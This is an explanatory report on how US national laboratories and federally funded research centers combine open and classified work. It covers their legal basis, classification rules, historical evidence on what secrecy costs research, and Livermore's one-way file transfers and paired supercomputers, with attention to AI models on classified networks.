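# National laboratories and federally funded research centers as bridges between open and classified AI work

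## What are national laboratories and federally funded research centers?

National laboratories and federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are American research institutions that work mainly for one government agency, often for decades. Universities, nonprofits or companies run nearly all of them on the government's behalf. Two of the best known, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began during the Second World War as parts of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The group now includes telescopes, a cancer laboratory, laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and policy institutes. Many do both open research, which they publish, and classified research, which only people with government permission may see. An institution is a hybrid if the two kinds of research share staff, methods or equipment. Several hybrids now run and test AI models from companies such as OpenAI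 and Anthropic, in some cases on computers that hold classified information.

Twelve agencies sponsor the 41 federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), according to Gallo (2026) in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a background report for Congress. The Department of Energy sponsors 16 and the Department of Defense (which also uses the name Department of War) sponsors 10. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reports in *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* that the 41 centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, almost all of it federal money. Its table *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers* puts Energy's share at $18.2 billion and Defense's at $7.1 billion. Gallo reports that FFRDCs did 5% of federally funded research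 and development in 1953 and 17% in 2024.

### The rule behind the name

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a category in procurement law, defined in section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. An FFRDC meets a special long-term research need that neither its sponsoring agency's staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. To do this, it gets more access than an ordinary contractor to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, and to government employees and facilities. In return, it must work in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms, but it may work for other agencies when the private sector cannot supply what they need.

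A written sponsoring agreement sets the terms for up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it after a review for up to five more. The regulation's section *Sponsoring agreements* requires a statement of the center's mission, a plan for its assets if the relationship ends, and a rule on whether it may take work from anyone besides the sponsor. It also requires a ban on bidding against other organizations for federal work, except for contracts to operate an FFRDC. The ban does not have to cover the parent organization, so the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that runs four FFRDCs, may compete for work that those four could not bid on.

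The ban makes the special access workable, because a missile maker has much less reason to hide its designs from an institution that can never bid against it than from a possible rival. An AI company with an unreleased model is in a similar position. Not everyone thinks the arrangement is still needed. Gallo cites the Professional Services Council, the contractors' trade association, which argued in 2012 that private firms could do systems engineering as well as the FFRDCs or better. It conceded that the centers maintain laboratories and test facilities that neither the government nor for-profit contractors have.

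The rule is being rewritten, though its substance has barely changed. An interim text, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025), put the FFRDC provisions into plainer English and renumbered them as subpart 35.4. The formal proposal to rewrite this part of the regulation followed on September 18, 2026, according to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* by Wiley's Government Contracts Practice (2026).

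Officials sort the centers into three kinds. Gallo counts 26 research and development laboratories, which invent and prototype new technology. Ten study and analysis centers advise agencies on policy and strategy. The remaining five, systems engineering and integration centers, help agencies specify, choose and test complicated systems such as satellites or command networks.

### Laboratories that the government owns and a contractor runs

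The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and 16 of them are "government-owned, contractor-operated". The government itself operates the other one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL). Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* traces the model to the Manhattan Project, when the government asked the University of California to operate what is now Los Alamos. The government owned the site, the buildings and the equipment, and the university supplied the employees and managers. Congress continued the arrangement in peacetime through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*.

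The Department of Energy sets the missions and pays, and the contractor hires the scientists and decides how to do the work. Their contract also serves as the sponsoring agreement under the Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements*. Federal employees in a field office on or near the site supervise the work daily. If the department is unhappy with a contractor, it can put the contract up for competition and bring in new management at the same site. This happened at Los Alamos in 2018, after health and safety problems, although Gallo notes that the University of California belonged to both the outgoing and the incoming team. More often, the contractor stays. UChicago Argonne won the contract for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, in 2006. Bennet (2026), in *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*, reported that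 a new five-year contract would keep it there from October 1, 2026.

The government chose contractors to run the laboratories, and still uses them, because they can recruit more freely than a government department can. Many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's staff.

Three of the 16 belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the rest of the weapon. The three spent about $10.7 billion of federal research money in fiscal 2024, roughly a third of the total for all FFRDCs, according to figures in Gallo's appendix.

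The department's Office of Science oversees ten others, including Argonne and Oak Ridge, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* page. Most of their work is open. Visiting scientists use their X-ray sources, neutron beams and supercomputers, and publish the results in journals. But the two groups' work overlaps. Livermore publishes a lot of unclassified physics and computer science, and Oak Ridge does some classified work on nuclear security.

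### The defense centers and their university cousins

The FFRDCs of the Department of Defense are a more mixed lot. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs six FFRDCs for six different sponsors. Together they spent about $2.4 billion of federal research money in fiscal 2024, by the figures in Gallo's appendix, and the largest, the National Security Engineering Center, serves the Department of Defense. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory ($1.36 billion), which builds and tests military electronics. Gallo traces it to wartime radar work, but the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* page gives its founding year as 1951. (The wartime radar work belonged to an earlier MIT laboratory, which closed after the war.)

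The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University is much smaller, at $147 million, and works on software and cybersecurity. The Institute for Defense Analyses runs a study center for the Pentagon and a mathematics and computing center for the National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking and electronic intelligence service. Three of RAND's four centers write studies for the Pentagon and the armed services.

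Congress caps the staff time that the Department of Defense can use at these centers each year. According to the department's page, the ceiling is 6,053 staff-years and requests far exceed it.

A university affiliated research center (UARC) is similar to a federally funded research center, but it must belong to a university and include education in its mission, and it has more freedom to compete for outside work. All 15 UARCs have sponsors in the Department of Defense. The department's *Engagement Guide* (2013) lets UARCs compete for science and technology work unless their contracts forbid it. It generally bars them from bidding against industry for development or production work that draws on expertise they gained under noncompetitive contracts.

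The best-known UARC, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), is a poor example of that freedom. *About APL* (2025) describes the laboratory's noncompete policies as strict, so APL behaves much like an FFRDC. It is also by far the largest UARC, accounting for $1.29 billion of the $2.18 billion obligated to all UARCs in fiscal 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations to University Affiliated Research Centers for research and experimental development*. About a third of APL's money came from NASA, so space science goes on there alongside secret work for the Navy.

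The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) lists the sponsor and operator of every FFRDC, but it does not show how much of a center's work is classified. The last column below is a rough guide based on each institution's mission.

| Institution | Sponsor | Operator | Open and closed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Energy (NNSA) | Triad National Security | Weapons work, largely classified; substantial open science |
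| Lawrence Livermore | Energy (NNSA) | Lawrence Livermore National Security | Weapons work, largely classified; substantial open science |
| Sandia | Energy (NNSA) | A Honeywell subsidiary | Weapons engineering, largely classified; some open research |
| Argonne | Energy (Office of Science) | UChicago Argonne | Mainly open |
| Oak Ridge | Energy (Office of Science) | UT-Battelle | Mainly open; some classified |
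| National Security Engineering Center | Defense | MITRE | Mixed |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Defense | MIT | Mixed, with much classified |
| Software Engineering Institute | Defense | Carnegie Mellon University | Mainly open; some classified |
| Center for Communications and Computing | National Security Agency | Institute for Defense Analyses | Mainly classified |
| National Defense Research Institute | Defense | RAND | Mixed; many public reports |
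| Applied Physics Laboratory (UARC) | Navy | Johns Hopkins University | Mixed |

### How classification works

Two legal systems govern secrets in these institutions. The one that covers most military and intelligence matters rests on presidential orders. Under this system, an official with the authority to classify must decide that information needs protection and assign it a level. President Obama's 2009 order set the levels by the harm a leak could reasonably cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

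Nuclear information falls under the Atomic Energy Act, which defines a category called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of such materials to produce energy. Information in this category is classified from the moment it exists, without any official decision, unless the government has declassified it or removed it from the category. Lawyers call this "born secret". On its face, the rule applies even to a private person who works out a weapon detail alone from library books. The rule's constitutional limits are unsettled. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

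Scientists began keeping nuclear research secret before either system existed. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study that treats the act as a possible precedent for classifying AI research, describes how the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues withheld several papers around 1940. One contained a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. This is only one case, and the German error mattered as much as the American silence, but it shows why governments accept the drawbacks of secrecy.

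To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after investigating the person's background. Most agencies grant Secret or Top Secret clearances. The Department of Energy grants its own, called L and Q, and Q covers the more sensitive weapons data. A cleared person must also have a "need to know," meaning that their job requires that particular information. For example, a metallurgist at Los Alamos with a Q clearance cannot browse warhead designs out of curiosity. Dividing secrets so that each cleared person sees only what their work requires is called compartmentalization.

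Classified work also has physical protections. It takes place in secure rooms with controlled entry, where staff generally leave their phones outside. The most sensitive intelligence must be handled in a specially accredited room called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Classified computers use air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet or to less protected networks, so new software and data must be brought in through an approved transfer. Anything taken out, even a harmless chart, must pass a release review. Laboratories also handle controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled designs, which they may not freely publish even though no clearance is needed to read it.

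### What would count as avoiding the costs

Secrecy slows research because fewer people can check a result, groups repeat each other's work, tools arrive late, and good job candidates go elsewhere. The argument for hybrid institutions, which do both open and classified work, is that the open side makes up for much of this. Staff can publish some of their work and test methods on unclassified problems before using them on classified ones. Judging this argument requires knowing which of these problems a hybrid removes, and compared with what alternative.

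How good a hybrid looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. Almost any hybrid will look good next to a weapons office that does no open work. A hybrid may look slow whatever it does next to a university department or a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models), but those institutions are not doing the secret part of the job. The fairest comparison is probably with two separate organizations, one open and one closed, that split the same work under a contract. If a hybrid does no better than that pair, combining open and secret work in one institution adds little.

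Each drawback needs its own evidence. For tools, the evidence is the transfer lag, the time between a model's public release and its use on a classified network. For people, it is whether hybrid institutions can hire AI researchers and whether the same researchers work on both sides. For ideas, it is whether classified work uses methods from the open side, and how much classified work reaches the open side through release review. Outside criticism is harder to measure because outsiders can judge only what the institution releases.

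Some delays at the laboratories have nothing to do with secrecy. Gallo quotes a 2013 report by three think tanks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation, which said the Department of Energy slowed routine decisions by requiring layers of advance approval. Sometimes the effect of secrecy can't be separated from other causes. Los Alamos shut down for seven months in 2004, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser accident partly blinded a student, so secrecy accounts for only part of that cost.

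The claim that these institutions avoid most of the drawbacks of secrecy holds if, ignoring ordinary bureaucracy, they do measurably better on most of them than separate open and closed organizations would. It fails if the closed side waits as long for tools, and has as much trouble finding staff and critics, as it would without an open side alongside it.

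## What does secrecy cost research?

Secrecy harms research in five ways: it duplicates work, weakens criticism, delays tools, shrinks the pool of staff and means fewer people build on the results. The extent of each harm depends on the field and on how long the secrecy lasts. The best measurements come from patents that the US government kept secret during the Second World War. Most other evidence comes from single projects. Three of the best known, on artificial stars for telescopes, laser fusion and magnetic fusion, ran partly at hybrid institutions.

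### The five costs and how to measure them

A researcher who cannot see a secret result may spend years, and often public money, rediscovering it. One could measure this duplication by the time between the first secret result and the first open one, and by how much the second group spent. The second group's independent work also checks the first group's answer, but the check helps only if the two teams can compare results, which secrecy usually prevents. Compartmentalization can cause the same problem between two cleared teams.

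Secret work also gets less criticism from outside. Outsiders can't measure whether errors last longer in classified work than in similar open work, so the evidence is mostly stories about mistakes that came out later. Secrecy can also do harm outside science. Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* lists wrong decisions among the harms of classification, because secrecy can keep relevant information from the people making them.

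People can't build on an invention they have never heard of. Patent citations, new products and the spread of new technical words give a rough measure of how much people build on one.

Classified projects also have fewer people to choose from. Some candidates can't get a clearance, and others don't want a job whose results they can't publish. Gordon Gould, one of the inventors of the laser, is an extreme case. In 1959 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, agreed to spend a million dollars on Gould's proposal to build one. It then classified the project, although Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had already published a similar idea. Gould could not get a clearance, so he could not work on the secret parts. According to Hecht's *The First Time the Laser Was Classified*, the classification grew out of an argument between ARPA and Bell Labs and delayed the laser work of both. Measuring this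 effect would require finding out what share of suitable candidates are ineligible, refuse the job or leave early, and how long a clearance takes.

For late tools, the measure is the transfer lag, which matters more the faster AI models improve.

Duplicated work and missing follow-on inventions mostly hurt outsiders, while weak criticism, a small hiring pool and late tools hurt the secret project itself. An institution's secret projects can therefore go well even when the secrecy badly hurts people outside.

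### What wartime patents show

In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defense. The office then stopped processing the application, and the inventor could not appeal. An inventor who disclosed the invention could lose the patent and, from 1941, faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross studied the effects of these orders. The government issued about 11,200 of them, covering roughly one in 25 wartime patent applications. They affected some fields much more than others. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, 45% of those in cryptography and 38% of those in radar had received an order. The shares were also high in synthetic rubber and fuel refining. Nearly all the remaining orders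 ended on November 30, 1945, which makes the episode unusually well suited to research.

Officials picked out the important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with public ones would mislead. Patents that had been under an order eventually collected more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. Gross therefore compared long secrecy with short secrecy. An application from 1940 could spend five years under an order, while one from the spring of 1945 spent only a few months. For each filing year, Gross compared the secret patents with others in the same technical class, then looked at how the gap changed from year to year. The comparison group included about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy and let through. If secrecy itself does harm, secret patents filed earlier should do worse relative to their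 contemporaries than those filed later.

Among patents from companies and inventors with no contract from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the main wartime agency for hiring outside researchers, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable patents ever to be cited. Secret patents from 1945 were about 6 points more likely to be cited, presumably because they were better inventions to begin with. From this difference, Gross estimates that the extra years of secrecy made a patent about 13 points less likely ever to be cited. That is a large effect in a group where 86% of all patents received at least one citation.

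The loss seems to have been temporary. Patents filed three or four years after a secret patent were less likely to build on it if it had stayed secret for long, but the difference faded among patents filed later. Gross describes this as a missing generation of inventions, after which the field caught up.

To measure commercial use, Gross studied Du Pont, which had more secrecy orders than any other American chemical manufacturer. Gross searched five editions of the company's product catalog for 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that had never come up for secrecy review appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups. The evidence covers only one company, and customers may have lost less than Du Pont did, since other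 products may have done the same jobs in the meantime.

Some inventors left the fields where they had received secrecy orders. Gross estimates that a non-contractor was about 40 percentage points less likely to patent in a field in the late 1940s if all of its wartime applications in that field had been made secret than if almost none had. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Some of these companies may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross doubts that this explains most of the change, because small companies reacted more strongly than large ones, which would find it easier to rely on trade secrets.

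The results for the government's research contractors are the most relevant to hybrid institutions. Gross found no detectable effect of longer secrecy on citations of their patents, and no clear sign that they left the affected fields. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to others, especially military suppliers, so their secret patents probably had a small cleared audience. They also had the government as a customer, which many other firms lacked. The data can't separate these explanations, or rule out a loss of about 6 points, which is within the margin of error. But the difference between contractors and everyone else is too large to attribute to chance, and it is the best statistical evidence that belonging to a secret research community reduces the harm secrecy does to research.

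The orders also seem to have kept the inventions secret. Gross tracked the use of new words from the titles of secret patents in millions of digitized books and the text of other patents. These words spread no faster than words from public patents until 1945, and then their use jumped.

Wartime patents are only a partial guide to AI. The orders stopped information from going out, but did not stop companies from buying the newest equipment or reading other people's patents. On a classified AI network, the late arrival of outside tools may be the bigger problem, and Gross's data cover neither that nor hiring. Gross also left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which mostly stayed secret after 1945, so the data omit the work most like that of today's weapons laboratories.

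AI also moves faster than synthetic rubber did. A leading AI model can be overtaken within months, so losing three or four years of follow-on work would matter more. But the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Gross takes this as a hint that the total harm to invention was limited, but has no clean comparison to test this.

### Artificial stars for telescopes

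Moving air blurs the view through any telescope on the ground. Adaptive optics corrects the blur by measuring how the air has distorted the light of a bright star, called the guide star, and bending a flexible mirror to cancel the distortion. The system repeats this every few thousandths of a second. The astronomer Horace Babcock proposed the method in 1953, long before anyone could build it. Even with good equipment, suitable guide stars were scarce, because a guide star must be bright and lie almost next to the object the astronomer wants to see. According to Physics Today's *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992), natural stars allow full correction in visible light over less than 1% of the sky.

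The US military had the same problem, because it wanted to take sharp pictures of satellites and to send laser beams through the air without the beams spreading out. In 1981 Julius Feinleib, of a Massachusetts company called Adaptive Optics Associates, suggested a solution in a classified proposal to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A laser pointed at the sky would scatter off the air several kilometers up and make an artificial star wherever the telescope was looking.

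Light from an artificial star at that height spreads out from a nearby point, so it passes through slightly different air from the nearly parallel rays of a real star. The error grows with the size of the telescope. In 1982 the physicist Will Happer suggested using a layer of sodium atoms 90 to 100 kilometers up, which glows when a laser of the right color hits it. His suggestion was in a secret report for Jason, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government. Some people at the group's meeting that year said they regretted that they could not tell astronomers.

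| Year | Secret work | Open work |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Feinleib proposes a laser guide star | |
| 1982 | Happer proposes using the sodium layer | |
| 1983 | Robert Fugate's Air Force team measures distortion with a laser star in New Mexico | |
| 1984 | Lincoln Laboratory does the same with the sodium layer | |
| 1985 | | Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie publish the idea in France |
| 1987 | | Laird Thompson and Chet Gardner make a sodium star in Hawaii, too blurred for measurements |
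| 1988 | Lincoln Laboratory sharpens images of real stars with a laser star | |
| 1989 | Fugate's team corrects images continuously on a 1.5-meter telescope | |
| 1990 | | Thompson starts again after two years without funding |

Foy and Labeyrie had the idea about four years after Feinleib. The gap was wider in experiments, where Fugate's team had measured the air's distortion with a laser star in 1983 and Thompson was still working toward such a measurement in 1991. Part of the reason was money, since the Pentagon was paying for several groups while Thompson went two years without any funding. But secrecy probably made it harder for the astronomers to get money, because funders of open research could not know that the method already worked. After the release, Fritz Merkle of the European Southern Observatory told Physics Today that the observatory had given its own laser-star work a higher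 priority because the American results had shown it was feasible.

The release came on May 27, 1991, at a meeting of the American Astronomical Society in Seattle. *Revolutionary Imaging*, by the Air Force historian Robert Duffner, reports that nearly 400 people heard Fugate announce that laser guide stars worked. He showed two images of a double star, one blank and the other sharp. Many in the audience were shocked to learn that the Air Force had funded this research since 1982.

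The end of the Cold War and the cancellation of a program to build ground-based laser weapons made the release possible. The secret teams also pushed for it, because they could see from the open journals and from talking to an official at the National Science Foundation that astronomers were about to repeat much of the teams' work at public expense. Even then, it took about a year to write new classification rules that satisfied the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department.

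In *Adaptive Optics in Astronomy* (1994), Thompson estimated that the release of the military's secret work would give astronomers laser-guided systems for visible light five to ten years earlier than they had expected. This is one scientist's forecast, but the secret work had overtaken Thompson's own project, and Thompson had little reason to flatter the military. The Air Force telescope in New Mexico turned out to be nearly identical, even in its detailed components, to designs that astronomers had already published.

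After getting the information, astronomers also began to get access to the hardware. Some began using the Air Force telescope in 1991. At Livermore, Claire Max's group set about making sodium stars with a laser that the laboratory had built to separate uranium isotopes. Lincoln Laboratory had developed a much smaller laser for the same purpose, and a group at the University of Chicago expected to use a mirror system from the missile defense program.

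The secret teams seem to have lost little, since they could read the astronomers' papers even though the astronomers could not read theirs. Lincoln Laboratory staff even published some of their laser research in the 1980s without mentioning its use for guide stars, according to a letter in Laser Focus World's *More history on laser guide star emission*. A hybrid institution makes this kind of two-way arrangement easy, but here it did not get the main idea out. Although Lincoln Laboratory belongs to MIT, which has its own astronomers, the idea reached astronomers through two people in France.

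### Two kinds of fusion

Laser fusion stayed secret longer because its physics is closer to that of weapons. The aim is to crush and heat a pellet of hydrogen fuel until its atomic nuclei join and release energy. In a method called indirect drive, the lasers heat the inside of a small metal container, and X-rays from its walls crush the pellet. A hydrogen bomb also crushes its fuel with X-rays, which come from an atomic bomb.

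John Nuckolls had been working on indirect drive at Livermore since 1960. By the end of the decade, Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had done secret work for the government, and the entrepreneur Kip Siegel were arriving at laser fusion by another route outside the lab. They thought they had invented it, and Brueckner began filing patents. Scienceline (2015) reports that officials suspected Brueckner of trying to profit from secrets learned as a government contractor. Such a suspicion is very hard to disprove when the evidence is classified. People who move between secret and open work run this risk whenever they have a good idea, which could make them more cautious about both kinds of work.

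The government declassified some of the basic ideas in the early 1970s but kept important details of indirect drive secret for another two decades. Livermore's scientists could describe their experiments only in general terms, and the Department of Energy several times stopped American scientists from attending international conferences. Meanwhile, researchers in Japan, Germany and elsewhere were working on the same problems.

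On December 7, 1993, after a review that took more than three years, the Department of Energy declassified most of the design of laser fusion fuel pellets. The decision was part of a wider "openness initiative" under Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, in which the department also disclosed secret nuclear tests. According to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994), the department noted in its announcement that foreign researchers were publishing work that in many cases duplicated unpublished American results. The department did not say how much this duplication had cost, but its admission carries some weight because it was describing the effects of its own policy.

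Foreign researchers could now see details of experiments on Nova, Livermore's big fusion laser. In 1995 Livermore's John Lindl published a 92-page review of indirect drive in the journal *Physics of Plasmas*. Carey Sublette's *Review of ICF Article* summarized it for readers interested in nuclear weapons. Livermore also began to present its next laser, the National Ignition Facility, as a tool for other sciences. *Science on the NIF* (1994), in Energy & Technology Review, discussed how the facility could help explain the pulsing of certain stars. In December 2022 the facility produced more fusion energy than its lasers delivered to the target. Nobody can say how much sooner this would have happened if the field had been open from the start. The main obstacle was probably the need for a much larger laser, which cost billions of dollars.

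In 1999, after allegations of Chinese spying at the weapons laboratories, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson changed rules including those on foreign visits and document declassification, according to a Belfer Center report on a workshop that year. *Science and Security at Risk*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that the department applied the new security measures to its unclassified laboratories, which had quite different needs. Those laboratories might have avoided the measures if a wholly separate organization had run them.

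Magnetic fusion, which holds hot fuel in place with magnetic fields, is a useful comparison because Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked on both kinds of fusion. The laboratory's own history lists it, under the name Project Sherwood, as one of the four parts of its first research plan in 1952. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all pursued it in secret at first. By 1958 all three had found that the fuel was much harder to hold than they had hoped, and the research had produced no weapon. They opened the field and showed one another their machines at a United Nations conference in Geneva that September.

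American and Soviet fusion researchers, working in secret, duplicated a good deal of each other's work. For example, physicists at Livermore and in the Soviet Union separately thought of the magnetic mirror, a tube whose magnetic field is stronger at each end and pushes escaping fuel back toward the middle.

Outside criticism soon proved useful once fusion research was open. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak had held much hotter fuel than its rivals. Many Western physicists doubted the measurements. A British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow, measured the temperature in 1969 and confirmed the Soviet claim. Princeton converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak within about a year, and tokamaks came to dominate the field. Before 1958, secrecy would have kept the Soviet team from announcing the result and foreigners from checking it.

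At that time, laser fusion had no such exchange. The Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Department of Energy, set different rules for the two fields in its *WNP 35 Classification Bulletin Lasers and Thermonuclear Burn* (1970). The bulletin treated holding fuel with magnetic fields alone as unclassified, and using lasers to crush materials to high density as classified. The comparison shows that a single laboratory could follow very different rules for two projects with the same distant goal, and that only one of those projects benefited from foreign skeptics. It does not cleanly measure how much secrecy harmed research, because laser fusion was more useful to a bomb designer.

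### Can a classified community replace an open one?

In *Secret Science*, the historian Peter Westwick (2000) describes a "classified community" in the national laboratories during the Cold War, with its own secret conferences, publications and interlocking committees. Scientists accepted secrecy for patriotic and practical reasons, then recreated many of the habits of ordinary science within that community. They also had a say in what was released. In *Secret science*, Manley (1950) explained the early declassification program to frustrated authors as a contest between security and openness, with scientists as the referees.

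The laser guide star is a good example of such a community. The first idea came from a company and the main improvement from an academic adviser. David Fried, at a second company, calculated the size of the errors. The Air Force and Lincoln Laboratory then tested Fried's theory with two different kinds of artificial star, and both found it held up well. By 1990 a Navy-sponsored group in San Diego had built a third version that used ultraviolet light, as its leader wrote in a letter to Physics Today's *Adaptive Optics*. A small open field might not have checked the work any better.

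The X-ray laser is a less happy example. In the 1980s Livermore was trying to build a weapon that would use the energy of a nuclear explosion to produce X-ray beams and destroy missiles in flight. Edward Teller, the laboratory's most famous physicist, wrote enthusiastic letters about its progress to senior officials. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programs, thought the letters were misleading, but the laboratory's director would not let him send a correction. Woodruff resigned from the post in 1985. Meanwhile, physicists at Los Alamos had found that the instruments in the underground tests could make the beam look brighter than it was.

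The classified community did its scientific job, since a rival laboratory found the flaw, but it was hard to get the criticism to the people paying for the project. In an open field, Woodruff or the Los Alamos group could have published their doubts for any official or journalist to read, whereas critics of classified work usually have to go through managers, who may have a stake in the project.

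An internal community also does little for a scientist's reputation outside. *Inside the Bomb Factory* (MIT Technology Review, 1997) reviewed *Nuclear Rites*, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson's book about his two and a half years among the weapons scientists at Livermore. In most sciences, people become known to strangers through published papers. Bomb designers can't publish their best work, and Gusterson argued that nuclear tests partly took the place of papers. A designer won colleagues' respect by getting a design accepted and then seeing it explode as predicted. That reputation is hard to take elsewhere because a university or company can't look up the work. The United States has held no nuclear explosive tests since 1992, so younger designers can't earn it in the same way.

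The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, has circulated an account in which Los Alamos and Sandia scientists describe losing touch with mainstream research once they began classified work. Some said that academics had refused to send them drafts of new papers. Most regretted that their secret research had not advanced their fields. These stories fit with what historians have found, though a disarmament group may prefer to pass on unhappy ones. Johnston (2011), in *Security and the shaping of identity for nuclear specialists*, describes how isolated and secret sites turned early reactor specialists into a separate discipline that differed from site to site.

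A classified community can therefore replace a fair amount of the technical criticism lost to secrecy, if it has rival groups that are free to check one another. It is much worse at correcting what managers tell their sponsors. It also does very little to help outsiders build on its inventions, and it can't give its members public careers.

It may also work less well for AI than it did for bombs. Most Americans who understood nuclear weapons design had clearances, so a secret conference could bring together nearly everyone able to spot a mistake. Most people who understand the leading AI models work for frontier developers or universities, and many have no clearance. The guide star teams could at least keep up with outsiders by reading their journals. Cleared AI researchers can also read published work, but it will not tell them everything they need to know, because frontier developers keep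 commercial secrets.

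## How do open and classified work coexist in one laboratory?

Programs and data can reach a hybrid institution's air-gapped classified computers within minutes, but nothing comes back until a trained reviewer has checked it. Lawrence Livermore's system is the easiest to follow in detail because the lab publishes its computing center's user manuals.

### Three zones and a one-way link

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's center has an open facility, split into two zones, and a classified facility. According to the laboratory, the collaboration zone may hold unclassified files, including export-controlled designs. The restricted zone may also hold unclassified information that the law protects more tightly, such as certain details of nuclear facilities and of the Navy's reactors. The classified facility may hold information up to Secret Restricted Data.

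Outside researchers can log in to the collaboration zone over the internet with a security token, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones*. For the restricted zone they also need a virtual private network, an encrypted connection to the laboratory. Someone working in the restricted zone can log in to a collaboration machine, but not the other way around.

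Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory divided its open, unclassified facility partly to let more people in. In a bulletin announcing the change, the laboratory explained that moving the restricted files to their own zone would make it easier for outside users to access the remaining machines, including users from countries the government considers sensitive.

To send a file to the classified side at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a user copies it into a folder on a transfer computer. Software then sends it over a one-way link, and the laboratory tells users to expect it in 10 to 15 minutes. For very large transfers, staff copy the files to tape and carry it across, which generally takes up to four hours. The link has room for one terabyte and the tape system for three, enough for the files of many large AI models. If a new tool takes months to reach Livermore's classified network,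 the link is not the cause of the delay.

Sending a file back is harder. The user needs a department head's or division leader's approval, which lasts a year and covers only certain kinds of files. A derivative classifier, an employee trained to recognize information that official guides list as classified, then inspects every file. Once the classifier approves it, the file takes another hour or two to cross by tape. The ordinary procedure accepts only text, so pictures and films go through a separate one.

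Secret networks are also separate from each other. Livermore has a smaller one for classified information outside the nuclear category. Its users can't send files to the main classified facility through the transfer service, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025).

### Paired supercomputers

The weapons laboratories buy open computers that closely resemble their classified ones, so scientists can develop a program on an open machine and then move it to a classified one. Large scientific programs need a lot of adjustment to run well on a particular kind of chip, and doing that work on the classified machine would use up its computing time and exclude everyone without a clearance.

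Livermore's classified machine, El Capitan, cost $600 million. The laboratory dedicated it in January 2025, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). Its peak speed is 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 quintillion calculations a second, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Description of Facilities and Resources*. Tuolumne, which is used for open work, has the same design and about a tenth of the speed. A much smaller related system, RZAdams, serves the restricted zone.

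Los Alamos is building a similar pair of supercomputers with the computer maker HPE and the chip company NVIDIA. Mission will do only classified work and replace a machine called Crossroads. Vision will do unclassified work, according to HPE. *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that each main processor should be more than three times as fast as those in Crossroads, and each graphics chip should have over 12 times the AI performance of those in Venado, the laboratory's current AI machine.

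| Machine | Laboratory | Use | Size | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | Classified | 2.79 exaflops | Dedicated January 2025 |
| Tuolumne | Livermore | Open | 0.288 exaflops | Ranked tenth in the world, November 2024 |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Classified | Four times the performance of its predecessor, according to HPE | First part due late 2026; full system 2027–2028 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Open | Same chip family as Mission | 2027–2028 |

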